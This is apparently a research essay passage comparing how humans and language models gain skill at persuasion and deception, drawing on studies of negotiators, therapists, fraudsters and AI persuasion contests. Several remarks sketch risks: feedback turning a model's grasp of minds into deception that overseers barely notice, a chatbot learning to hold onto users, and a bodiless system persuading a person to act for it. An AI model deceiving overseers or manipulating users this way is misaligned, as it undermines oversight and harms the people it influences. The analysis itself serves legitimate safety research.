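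Another reason late signers are a poor stand-in for language models is that they lack other people's conversations, which a model has more of than anything else. The closest human equivalent of a model that has finished pre-training would be a child who could overhear everybody but never join in. The evidence from late signers doesn't show how that child would do. If their difficulty comes from missing grammar, text is full of sentences like "Miriam said that she baked the bread". If it comes from missing talk about what people think and know, novels contain plenty of it.

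The children in Bucharest also differ from a model because neglect harmed them while their brains were still growing. It may have reduced their ability to learn, as well as depriving them of things to learn from. Pre-training on text doesn't obviously reduce a model's ability to learn.

Other differences make the comparison less favourable to a model. Children have brains that evolved among other people, and some psychologists think that part of the brain is specialised for understanding minds. If they are right, conversation might only need to activate or exercise this ability, and very little conversation could be enough. A fast learner in the hiding game needed about ten rounds, but she already had an evolved brain and nearly three years of life in a family. A model has neither, so it might need far more practice. The evidence from children therefore doesn't establish even a minimum amount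 of practice for a machine.

The hiding game is more useful as an example of what practice can add to understanding. Its feedback is close to reinforcement learning, with treats as the reward, while the lessons about pencil boxes are more like learning from examples and explanations. The children who already understood other people's minds needed the least feedback. The fast group misled the experimenter in about a third of the rounds one day and in all of them the next. If a model can get a usable form of that understanding from text, a small amount of feedback might be enough to turn it into deception, and overseers would have only a short period in which the deception was clumsy enough to notice.

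## Whether practice makes adults better at persuading and lying

The children in the hiding game learned within seconds whether they had misled the experimenter. Adults who persuade people for a living may wait months to learn whether they succeeded, and sometimes they never find out. This limits how much they can learn from practice.

### Two conditions for expertise

Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when a professional's intuition deserves trust. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgments are often wrong, while Klein had studied experts, such as fire commanders, whose intuitions were often right. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must contain stable regularities, so that what the expert notices reliably predicts what will happen. The expert must also have enough opportunity to learn these regularities, which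 takes long practice and quick, clear feedback.

The regularities can be statistical, as in poker, which Kahneman and Klein count as an environment where people can become skilled. A player who bluffs with a worthless hand by betting the size of the pot makes money over time if her opponents fold more than half the time, and she learns the result of each bluff almost at once. She might need about 400 bluffs to distinguish a tactic that works 55% of the time from one that only breaks even, but a regular player can make that many.

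A fundraiser has a harder time telling whether her appeals work. If she writes to a donor in October and he sends money in December, he may be someone who gives every Christmas anyway. If he stops giving, he probably won't tell her why. If she asks him to leave the charity something in his will, she may retire before she learns whether he did.

A fundraiser can also create false evidence for her own beliefs. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to sense which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and because he didn't wash his hands, he gave them the disease. Similarly, if a fundraiser decides that a donor has lost interest and stops calling him, he probably will lose interest, which will seem to confirm her judgment.

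Someone running a fake investment fund gets quick feedback on the early steps, such as whether a stranger agrees to meet them or makes a first payment. Later, an investor who trusts them may behave the same way as one who has reported them to the police. The clearest feedback on the whole scheme comes when it collapses, when they can do little with it. Kahneman and Klein use the term *fractionated expertise* for skill at some parts of a job and not others. A fraudster could be excellent at first meetings but little better than a beginner at maintaining the deception for years.

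Kahneman and Klein were writing about judgment, not influence, but influence depends on judgments about what people want and how they will react.

### Practice at lying

People usually take longer to lie than to tell the truth, partly because they have to hold back the true answer. In *Learning to Lie*, Van Bockstaele, Verschuere and colleagues (2012) tested whether practice reduces this delay. They asked students yes-or-no questions about their day, such as whether they had drunk water. The colour of the answer labels signalled whether to lie.

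All the students lied half the time in the first and last rounds. During a long training phase between those rounds, one group lied on 75% of the questions, another on 50% and the third on 25%. The researchers produced these proportions by varying how often students lied on one set of questions. On a second set, students lied half the time throughout. The analysis covered 42 students, 14 in each group. The table shows how many milliseconds longer they took to lie than to tell the truth.

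| Lies during training | Varied questions, before | Varied questions, after | Other questions, before | Other questions, during | Other questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 111 | 24 | 222 | 53 | 180 |
| 50% | 226 | 131 | 148 | 145 | 171 |
| 25% | 189 | 269 | 163 | 239 | 127 |

While students were lying often, they got faster at lying in general. Afterwards, the advantage remained only for the lies they had practised. That result is tentative, because the groups' change in errors on those questions was statistically reliable but their change in speed was not.

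Van Bockstaele and colleagues measured how quickly the students lied and how many mistakes they made, but a quicker lie isn't necessarily more convincing. A suspect who answers without hesitating may seem honest or may sound rehearsed. The students had no listener whose reactions they could learn from, so the experiment shows the effect of repetition alone. Repetition made familiar lies easier to tell, which would help a person under questioning but matters less in text chat, where the reader can't see how much effort a reply took.

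### Learning to negotiate

People can learn to negotiate better by watching. *Learning Negotiation Skills* (Nadler, Thompson and Van Boven, 2003) compared four kinds of training: teaching principles, revealing information about the negotiation, having people draw analogies between cases, and letting them observe. The observers improved most but were the least able to explain what they had learned. The people who were taught principles or given information did not differ reliably from any other group.

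This result weakens the argument that social skill is tacit and so must be learned by taking part. The observers seem to have picked up tacit knowledge just by watching. But they were adults who had been bargaining since childhood, which presumably helped them understand what they saw. The experiment can't show that observation would work for someone who had never bargained.

Tacit knowledge can also be written down. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first say how. Researchers asked the nurses about particular cases and identified the signs they were using, some of which were not yet in the nursing or medical literature. The researchers then wrote a training programme for new nurses.

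People also learn far more from written cases when they draw lessons from several together than when they study one at a time, according to research by the psychologists Leigh Thompson, Jeffrey Loewenstein and Dedre Gentner, described in *Putting Negotiation Training to Work* from Harvard's Program on Negotiation.

There is also evidence for practice. Van Boven and Thompson (2003), in *A Look into the Mind of the Negotiator*, compared training based on experience with training based on instruction. Experience was more likely to make people think about a negotiation the way successful negotiators did, though understanding a negotiation well doesn't guarantee a good deal. After ten weeks of experience-based training, people's thinking resembled that of novices who had reached the best possible deals, except that it was more abstract. Some beginners had apparently started with roughly the understanding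 that others needed ten weeks to acquire.

### Therapists' years of experience

Psychotherapists spend their careers trying to change how people think and behave by talking to them, and researchers can measure their patients' symptoms. In *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016), Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues studied 170 therapists at the counselling centre of a large US university. The records covered an average of almost five years per therapist and 6,591 patients, who filled in a questionnaire about their symptoms and daily lives before each session. The centre assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free slot, so it wasn't deliberately sending the hardest cases to the most experienced staff.

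The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients in clinical trials. This figure fell by 0.012 for every year of experience a therapist gained, a tiny decline equivalent to one fewer success among 148 patients each year. But the 95% confidence interval for the decline runs from 0.004 to 0.021, so the data don't support the idea that therapists got better on average. The decline remained when the researchers allowed for how ill the patients were at the start, how many patients each therapist was seeing, and how long ago the therapist had begun training.

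Goldberg and colleagues report that 67 of the 170 therapists improved, but about half would have appeared to improve by chance even if nobody's skill had changed.

Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does practice really make perfect?*, repeated the study in Germany and found largely no association between experience and outcome. A 1995 meta-analysis had linked experience to modestly better results. But it compared different therapists at one point in time, and experienced therapists may differ from trainees in other ways. For example, some weaker therapists may have left the profession.

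Experience did seem to help therapists keep their patients. The odds that a patient would leave after only one or two sessions fell by about 2% for each year of experience. Therapists can easily tell when a patient hasn't come back, which may be why this improved when recovery didn't. If so, therapists were learning to keep their patients without learning to make them better, much as a chatbot trained on repeat visits might learn to keep its users.

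All of these therapists were trained or in training, and they had spent their lives talking to people. The study therefore shows that more practice added little to the skill they already had, but it can't show how well someone with no practice would do.

### Professionals who face liars

A detective who believes a liar usually has no reason to look at the case again. She remembers the lies she caught, while the ones that fooled her still look like honest answers. Because she rarely gets feedback on the lies she missed, she shouldn't be expected to improve much, according to Kahneman and Klein's conditions.

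The evidence they cite is consistent with this, though little of it concerns lying specifically. They describe a review by the psychologist James Shanteau, who sorted professions into those whose experienced members performed well and those whose experienced members performed poorly. Court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts, all of whom deal with people who may be misleading them, were among those who performed poorly. Auditors appeared in both groups. They may be expert with hard figures, such as what customers owe a company, but do much less well with signs of fraud.

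Statistical rules can do better with the same kind of evidence. Kahneman and Klein cite a meta-analysis of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine, that compared experts' judgments with mechanical predictions. The mechanical method was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with no difference in the other 65. The tasks on which the mechanical method had a large advantage included spotting people who were faking illness. Kahneman and Klein explain that statistical analysis is better at finding weak cues and that a formula applies them consistently, whereas a person may judge the same case differently on another day.

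A person's failure to learn from experience doesn't show that there is nothing to learn. A detective might need to conduct thousands of interviews, and learn whether each person lied, to find a weak sign of lying. An AI system trained on records of those interviews, including who lied, could find the sign without interviewing anyone. The same is true of persuasion, if someone has recorded whether each attempt worked.

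If people who face liars every day, such as detectives, don't learn to detect them, deceivers have less need to become skilled. Overseers who read an AI system's answers are in much the same position as detectives, unless they can find out independently which answers were false.

### What the feedback has to show

Suppose a man sells magazine subscriptions by phone. If he reads the same script a thousand times, he will become fluent, as the students did with their practised lies. If he changes the script according to who says yes, he will sell more subscriptions, but some buyers may cancel the next day. To learn how to make sales that last, he also has to find out who cancelled.

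The therapists in Goldberg's study seem to have had the equivalent of the cancellation figures. They could see their patients' scores throughout treatment and use them as they wished, yet on average they didn't improve. A therapist can tell from the scores whether a patient is getting worse, but not which of her remarks was a mistake or whether another approach would have worked. So feedback on the right outcome isn't enough if the learner can't connect it to what she did.

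She may also ignore it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value, but he still felt that he understood each candidate. Therapists also tend to overestimate their effectiveness, according to research that Goldberg and colleagues cite.

Better-organised feedback may help. Goldberg and a different group of colleagues also studied therapists who had a clearer system of feedback, and their results suggested that these therapists could improve with experience. *The role of deliberate practice* (2015) includes a closer analysis of 17 of its therapists, who had 1,632 clients between them. Years of experience did not predict these clients' results, but the time therapists spent working on their skills did. In a replication, however, Janse and colleagues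 (2022) found that the total time therapists said they spent on learning activities did not predict results.

People who run training often don't check whether it improves results either. According to Psychotherapy Bulletin, almost all studies of the effects of training used therapists' satisfaction with it instead of measuring results.

### The manipulators nobody catches

Successful manipulators could reveal the most about practice at manipulation, but they have good reasons not to volunteer for research. Those who have been caught are easier to study, but they are a biased sample.

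Suppose the police catch 10 of 100 careful fraudsters and 60 of 100 careless ones. A researcher who visits them in prison will meet six careless fraudsters for every careful one. She may conclude that most fraudsters are careless, although only half are, and she will learn little about how the careful ones became skilled.

The sample could also exaggerate the role of practice. People who have committed fraud for longer have had more time to be caught, so prisons may hold a disproportionate number of experienced fraudsters. Someone who succeeded at their first fraud and then stopped would probably never appear in any study, though such a case would be the best human evidence that someone can deceive well without first practising on victims.

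## What face, voice and physical presence add

Therapists and detectives mostly learn their work in person, so their careers can't show how much physical presence contributes. Philosophers have mostly argued about whether people need a body to learn a skill, while experiments on persuasion mostly measure what physical presence adds when people use the skill.

### The dispute between Dreyfus and Collins

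Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at Berkeley and an early critic of AI research, held that skill depends on using a body to cope with situations. A learner driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her, while an experienced driver goes by the sound of the engine and the slope of the road, without thinking of a rule. Dreyfus thought that no set of rules could replace this skill, because the driver would need further rules to tell her when the first ones applied. He likewise denied that someone who had learned to talk as surgeons do would understand surgery unless she could also tell one cut from another and judge which was right.

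Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, disagreed, partly because of his own experience. He spent decades among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. He never built a detector, but he learned to follow their arguments and join in. He calls this *interactional expertise*, fluency in the language of a practice without the ability to carry it out. In a 2006 test, Collins and a physicist each answered technical questions about the field in writing, and most of the physicists who read both sets of answers couldn't tell which were his.

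Both sides have cited as support the case of Madeleine, whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks describes in *The Man Who Mistook His Wife for a Hat*. She was blind from birth and had cerebral palsy, and at sixty she had never really used her hands. She hadn't learned Braille, so what she knew of books came from people reading to her. Yet Sacks found her an intelligent and fluent talker. If people had to handle things to understand them, she should have talked about the world much less well than she did.

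Dreyfus replied that Madeleine did have a body. She had physical feelings as well as emotions, and other people moved her around in the world, so she shared much of what they talked about. Collins thinks this is too little bodily experience to explain how much she understood, and that she got the rest from conversation. On his account, a community's language depends on its members' bodies, because people who couldn't sit would have no use for the word "chair". But one member can learn the language from the others even if her own body is very different from theirs.

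Collins's view helps the case for language models in one way, since the people who wrote their training text had bodies. But he thinks this kind of learning requires conversation. People had talked with Madeleine all her life, and the physicists could correct Collins when he got something wrong. Neither learned from static text, so his view doesn't show that a model could.

Persuasion also differs from surgery in that it can be done entirely in words, as it is by a salesman who works by text chat. If a learner has mastered what sellers say to customers and what they say to each other about selling, it is hard to see what bodily skill she would still lack.

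### People who have never seen a face

Studying adults who have been blind from birth partly tests whether people need to see faces to understand minds. Marina Bedny, Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Rebecca Saxe (2009) scanned the brains of a small group of these adults while they listened to stories about what people believed. The blind adults used much the same brain regions for this as sighted adults do, even when a character had learned something by seeing it. Some blind children are late to pass false-belief tasks, but these adults had learned to reason about other people's beliefs without ever seeing a face.

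Blind people can also mislead others about what they have experienced. Collins and his colleagues had blind people pretend to be sighted in typed answers. Sighted judges each questioned a blind player and a sighted one, and usually couldn't tell which was which. When sighted people pretended to be blind, blind judges usually caught them. Collins's explanation is that blind people spend their lives among people who talk about seeing, while few sighted people spend much time among the blind.

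Late-signing deaf children, who fell behind, could see faces but lacked conversation. The ages and tests differ too much for a strict comparison with blind people, but conversation seems to matter more than faces for learning about minds. Blind people still get interactive feedback all their lives through voices, touch and company, so their success doesn't show that a learner could do without it.

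### Asking in person and by email

Asking for a favour in person can work much better than asking by email. In 2017 Mahdi Roghanizad and Vanessa Bohns published an experiment in which 45 people each asked ten strangers to fill in a survey. All used the same script, but about half asked in person and the rest by email. About seven in ten strangers agreed in person, compared with about one in fifty by email, so asking in person was roughly 34 times as effective. The people who sent emails had expected to do about as well as those who asked in person.

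The in-person and email requests differed in more than physical presence. Strangers who refuse someone in person have to watch the reaction, but they can leave an email unopened. The email also asked them to click on a link from somebody they didn't know. Roghanizad and Bohns think the senders, who knew their own request was honest, didn't realize how suspicious it would look to a stranger. Sending a single email also gave them no chance to respond to doubts. They could do that in a live text chat, so the gap would probably be smaller there, though this experiment can't show by how much.

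The lower success rate of email is also less of an obstacle to a program than to a person. To get seven completed surveys, someone could ask ten people in person or email about 340. A program can send 340 emails in seconds, though a spam filter may block them.

### Political messages in video and text

Faces and voices seem to add far less when the aim is to change political opinions than when it is to get someone to fill in a survey, which doesn't require a change of mind. *The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) tested 7,609 Americans with 48 political advertisements and 24 widely watched YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, the study randomly assigned the participant to watch the video, read a transcript that also described the important visuals, or see nothing.

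Participants rated how much they agreed with the message's main claim, for example that public colleges should be free. Those who had seen or read the message also rated whether they believed the event had happened, for example that Senator Bernie Sanders had really said this. The table gives the differences, measured in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Comparison | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
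|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | Video over text | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Agreement with the claim | Video over text | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Agreement with the claim | Text over nothing | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Willingness to share the message | Video over text | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Interest in learning more | Video over text | 0.01 | 0.01 |

If opinions follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.1 standard deviations means that the average viewer agrees with the claim more strongly than 54% of readers do, compared with 50% if video had no advantage. For belief that the event happened, the figure is about 60%. The largest gain in agreement that video produced for any clip was smaller than the smallest gain in belief that the event happened.

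This experiment measures the effect of face and voice without feedback. Wittenberg and colleagues estimate that as much as half of a video's effect on attitudes comes from something other than its information, but the whole effect is small. They think the experiment probably overstates video's advantage over text, because a transcript is awkward to read and a proper article might have persuaded people more.

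Video's larger effect on belief is more useful to a deceiver than to an advocate. Someone who forges a clip of a senator may only need viewers to believe that the senator said those words, whereas an advocate wants them to agree with a position, such as that college should be free. However, Wittenberg's participants saw clips that had circulated publicly, and people who expect forgeries may trust video less than those participants did.

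### Whether good listening persuades

A live conversation also lets a persuader show that she is listening. In *Listen for a change?* (Santoro, Broockman and colleagues, 2025), trained canvassers held video conversations of about ten minutes with 1,485 people in the US about unauthorized immigration. For each conversation, the researchers independently randomized whether the canvasser told a persuasive story about an undocumented immigrant and whether she listened to the participant's opinions attentively and without judgment. Comparing the four resulting kinds of conversation shows what the story and the listening each contributed.

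The story reduced prejudice and changed people's views on policy, and the effects lasted at least five weeks. Good listening improved participants' opinion of the canvasser and made them think more about what she said, but it didn't make the story more persuasive.

So people can like a persuader more without agreeing with her more. That weakens the idea that a text-only system must persuade badly because it can't build rapport. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly found that when they made an AI write short text messages at human speed, people rated it as more humanlike, but it persuaded them less.

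However, all the conversations in Santoro and colleagues' experiment took place by video, so the experiment doesn't measure what seeing the canvasser contributed. A persuader can also listen to find out what to say next. A canvasser who learns that a man is worried about his wages can talk about wages, whether or not he feels that she listened well.

### Models that speak

Most experiments on AI persuasion have used text. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) includes a spoken experiment with PersuasionTrace, a system for tracking people's beliefs during a conversation. In that experiment, 24 people each had a four-turn conversation with GPT-5 about a claim such as "Social media are making people stupid". GPT-5 argued against whichever side the person leaned towards.

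These people moved towards GPT-5's side significantly more than a control group of nine, who discussed something unrelated. So did 32 people who had the same kind of conversation in text. GPT-5 can therefore persuade people by voice, but the experiment doesn't show whether the voice helped. Moore and colleagues compared each group with the control group and warn against reading much into differences between groups, partly because they collected data from some groups at different times.

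The groups were also too small to reveal a modest difference. With 24 people in one and 32 in the other, a standard test has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about three quarters of a standard deviation. That is roughly seven times the larger of video's two advantages over text in changing attitudes.

GPT-5 also got less out of the spoken conversations than a person would have. One program turned each participant's speech into text and another read GPT-5's replies aloud, so GPT-5 had the participant's words but not her tone of voice. Participants could read a transcript during the conversation, so they didn't have to rely on sound alone. A system that processed the sound directly might detect a doubtful tone, but this experiment didn't test one.

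Speaking could even make a model less persuasive. In Hackenburg's experiments, AI's advantage seemed to come from the amount of information it supplied, and its replies averaged 294 words. An average reply would take about two minutes to say at an ordinary speaking rate of 150 words a minute. A listener couldn't skim it as a reader can, and would probably interrupt.

### Tasks that depend on presence

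Presence seems to help most when a persuader wants a quick yes from a stranger. Refusing is awkward in person, and the stranger has little other evidence that the request is genuine. Trusting a request is different from liking the person who makes it. A bank clerk told to make an unusual transfer may not care whether the sender is charming, but she may want to hear his voice before she acts. A fraudster who writes well could fail at that point for lack of a convincing voice, and gaining one might let him succeed without any more skill at handling people.

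Seeing or hearing the other person probably also helps a persuader notice hesitation, though none of these experiments measured that directly. If a customer says "yes, fine" after a long pause, a seller on the phone can ask what is bothering her. In text, the seller sees only "yes, fine", and perhaps that the reply was slow. Asking whether anything is holding her back can partly make up for this, but only if she knows and is willing to say. Missing signs of hesitation should matter most where people have reasons to hide their doubts, as in a negotiation.

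For arguments about policy, presence seems to add little. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that people might be either more or less persuasive in settings such as courtrooms and negotiations, where rapport and the speaker's standing may matter more. Their contests between AI and expert persuaders can't settle this, because the experts had to type.

A persuader can benefit greatly from being physically present without having learned her skill in person. The people who asked strangers to fill in a survey had no special training, yet the same script worked far better when they delivered it in person. A system without a body could get much of that advantage by paying someone to ask for it, although it would first have to persuade that person by text.

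## How models compare with experienced human persuaders

Policy arguments lose little persuasive force in text, so text chat is a reasonable place to compare language models with experienced persuaders. Researchers have tested how well models understand what people believe, and have had models and people try to persuade the same audience. Models are better at persuading people than at using what they know about people's beliefs.

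### What models learn about beliefs from text

Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, asked whether exposure to language alone could make a learner sensitive to other people's beliefs. They wrote new versions of the false-belief task so that OpenAI's GPT-3 could not have seen them. In one, Sean puts a book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. The story ends "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the researchers compared the probabilities GPT-3 gave to "box" and "basket". In other versions, Sean watches Anna move the book, so the right answer is "basket" instead of "box".

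GPT-3 favoured the right word in 74.5% of 192 passages. People who completed the same sentences were right 82.7% of the time, but that figure excludes almost half of the 1,156 participants, mostly because they failed questions about what happened in the story. Among all participants who named one of the two places, accuracy was 73.1%, about the same as GPT-3's.

What Sean had seen also affected people's answers beyond what GPT-3's probabilities could explain. Trott and colleagues concluded that exposure to language may explain part of the human ability but not all of it, although GPT-3 was trained on about 2,000 times as many words as a ten-year-old has heard. This version of GPT-3 had also learned from more than static text, because OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. The original version did worse.

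*Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on static text, from a replication with 41 open-weight models. Only 14 responded reliably to what the character knew, and the average score was 56.4%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. But the best models matched GPT-3's 74.5%, and one of the top performers had no instruction training. Larger models generally did better, though all 41 were small enough for the researchers to run themselves.

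More capable models can pass the classic false-belief tests and still fail when the story changes slightly. According to the review *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solves about as many of these tasks as a six-year-old. The review also describes an experiment by Ullman with a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that someone who found the bag would expect chocolate. When Ullman made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible, GPT-3.5 failed to predict that the person would no longer expect chocolate.

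### Knowing what someone believes and using it

A persuader also has to use what she knows about the other person. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The researchers asked each model whether Mary was aware of the mould, whether she would pay or report it, and, after telling the model that she had paid, whether that was reasonable. Each question had two possible answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the models.

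| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was it reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 49.5 | 15.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9 | 67.0 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5 | 98.5 | 64.4 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 73.8 | 65.8 |
| o1-preview | 95.6 | 84.1 | 59.5 |

GPT-4o scored 15.3%, where guessing would give 50%, so it usually judged people as if they knew everything in its prompt. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. Even when the researchers told GPT-4o to think step by step, it predicted that a neighbour who saw her with the toolbox would call animal control.

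Models often did better when reminded of their own answer about what Mary knew. The reminder raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 67.0% to 96.9% on predicting what people would do, and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judging whether their behaviour was reasonable. GPT-4o still got only 42.2% of the judgements right.

*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found similar gains from reminders in three smaller models. But the gap between recognising a belief and using it depended heavily on the test. On another set of stories, the same models were about equally weak at both. They also had trouble following beliefs that changed over time, and worked examples raised one model's score on that test only from 19.7% to 32.6%.

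The models could describe a person's mind but often didn't apply the description, which resembles what we would expect if influence must be practised on people. A seller with the same weakness might know that a customer hasn't heard about a rival's lower price, and then mention the rival to explain why her own price is higher. However, these tests ask a model to predict what a character in a story will do, not to influence anyone.

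### Persuading people without finding out what they think

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tests influence directly with a game in which a persuader tries to get a listener to choose a particular one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as how fast AI develops and how much the public trusts it. The persuader knows all nine effects, but the listener knows only five. Revealing two of the other four would win the listener over, but revealing all four would make the listener prefer a different proposal, so the persuader has to work out which ones to reveal.

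In some games the researchers told the persuader what the listener knew and wanted, and in others the persuader had to find out by asking. The listener was a program that responded only to relevant facts, a person playing a role with assigned values, or a person choosing by their own values. The table shows how often human persuaders and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 succeeded.

| Listener | o3, had to find out | People, had to find out | o3, told | People, told |
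|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| Person with assigned values | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| Person with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When o3 had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than a persuader revealing facts at random. o3 asked fewer questions than people (4.7 per game against 6.1) and revealed about twice as many facts (5.3 against 2.5). With human listeners who had been assigned values, it asked only 0.4 questions per game and still persuaded them about half the time. Moore and colleagues calculated that the same messages would have persuaded the program in only 2% of those games.

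People were easier to persuade than the program, partly because they volunteered information, which the program never did. For example, a person might reveal what she cared about by asking which proposal was best for the environment. When two proposals seemed equally good, people may also have gone along with the persuader, while the program always kept its first choice.

So o3 could persuade people without the skill needed for the game with the program. The reason it lacked that skill is less clear. It may have had no usable model of the listener's mind, trouble planning several steps ahead, or difficulty with the program's terse replies. The comparisons with human listeners were also small, with o3 playing between 18 and 43 games in each condition. Its lead over human persuaders was statistically reliable only when the researchers told the persuaders what the listener knew and wanted.

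### The contest with expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues ran a much larger study with far more experienced human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, AI systems from several companies and human persuaders argued for ten UK policies. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and participants weren't told whether their partner was a person or an AI.

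The researchers helped the human experts by offering prizes of up to £1,000 and letting the debaters choose the policies by vote. All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The selected laypeople came from a tournament with 1,154 entrants.

| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
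|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected laypeople | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.9 years of competing on average, 8 hours of paid research, about 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Median of about 10,000 career conversations, a week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's lead over every human group was well beyond what chance would explain. Of the people who initially opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34% for the human groups. The researchers also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and even the best human, a debater, was 4 points below the AI average.

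In the fourth experiment, 18 canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to the AI gave about 15p more (14.7 percentage points of the bonus) than people who talked to a canvasser. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points and the canvassers by 6.6. The AI's strategy, which had worked in earlier research, was to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Giving up a few pence of a bonus is a small sacrifice, but it is still an action and not only a stated opinion.

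### What years of practice added

The canvassers' 10,000 conversations seem to have given them little advantage in this task. They moved opinion by 6.9 points, while the selected laypeople moved it by 7.2 after about 13 practice conversations. The comparison is rough because the two groups took part in different experiments. The tournament also selected people who were already good at the task, so the laypeople's score reflects talent as well as practice.

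Canvassers may have learned skills that didn't help them in this contest. Collecting donations in the street teaches them whom to approach and how to keep people from walking away, but here a computer chose their partners and the researchers paid those partners to take part. Canvassers also normally benefit from the awkwardness of refusing someone in person. Their scores therefore show that their skill transferred poorly to typed arguments about policy, not that they had learned nothing.

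Until this point, none of the human persuaders had learned how much they were changing people's opinions. The selected laypeople knew only whether they had advanced in the tournament, and the debaters received no scores in their practice conversations. Based on Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we would therefore expect these persuaders to improve little, however many conversations they had.

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 43 of the debaters the missing feedback. Over two four-hour sessions, the debaters reread their earlier conversations and saw how far each one had shifted the other person's opinion. They could also see what the AI would have said at any point, read the researchers' instructions to it, and practise against it. Then they argued for the same policies again.

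After coaching, the debaters wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable factual claims. But their effect on opinion rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5). The true gain could be zero, or it could be 2.5 points, which would be substantial given that they started at about 8. The AI led the uncoached debaters by 6.0 points in their experiment and the coached debaters by 4.1 points in theirs.

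This is evidence that a day of feedback doesn't make an expert as persuasive as AI, but it is weaker evidence about what more feedback could do. Each debater had only about 20 scored conversations to learn from, and people's opinions shift for many reasons. Suppose the shifts vary with a standard deviation of 20 points. A debater who told stories in ten conversations and quoted statistics in the other ten would see a gap of at least 9 points between the two methods about a third of the time, even if they worked equally well. A developer who trains a model on thousands of scored conversations can average out much of this noise.

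The coaching also combined feedback with extra practice and a chance to copy the AI, so the experiment can't show what each part contributed. Because every returning debater received the coaching, it can't show whether they would have improved just by doing the task again.

### An AI that writes at human speed

Debaters took about a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI replied in less than a second with 294 words. To find out how much these differences mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some AI systems wait as long as a debater would and write messages of about the same length as a debater's.

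The restricted AI did no better than the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6), while the unrestricted AI persuaded people by 4.2 points more than the restricted one. AI's lead over the best humans therefore seems to come from how much it can write and how fast. If the lead came from choosing better words or judging people better, more of it should have remained when the messages were short.

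But the tie also shows that a restricted model can match some of the best debaters in the world even after they have been coached. Anyone who thinks models are bad at influencing people because they lack practice has to explain both this tie and the AI's larger lead. The AI still had one advantage, since its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the debaters. Multiplying by message length gives about 350 words per conversation for the AI and 280 for the debaters.

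Hackenburg and colleagues think that writing more helps mainly because it leaves room for more factual claims. The restriction cut the AI's checkable claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. It also lowered people's ratings of the strength of the arguments and how much they had learned, by nearly twice as much as it lowered their ratings of how well they felt understood. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

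Earlier work supports the same conclusion. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 19 models talked with nearly 77,000 people. The Decoder's *AI persuades best by overwhelming people with information* reports that models told to use facts and evidence were 27% more persuasive than models given basic instructions. They were also more persuasive than models told to tell stories or ask about the person's views first. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In election experiments described in Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), chatbots told not to use facts were far less persuasive.

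The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, though. The coached debaters' 54% gain was only about 1.6 claims, which implies that they made four or five per conversation. They were as persuasive as an AI that made 12, so they apparently persuaded people more per claim, perhaps because of their years of practice. Claims may also matter less when the aim is to get people to act. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another of their studies, in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take real political action.

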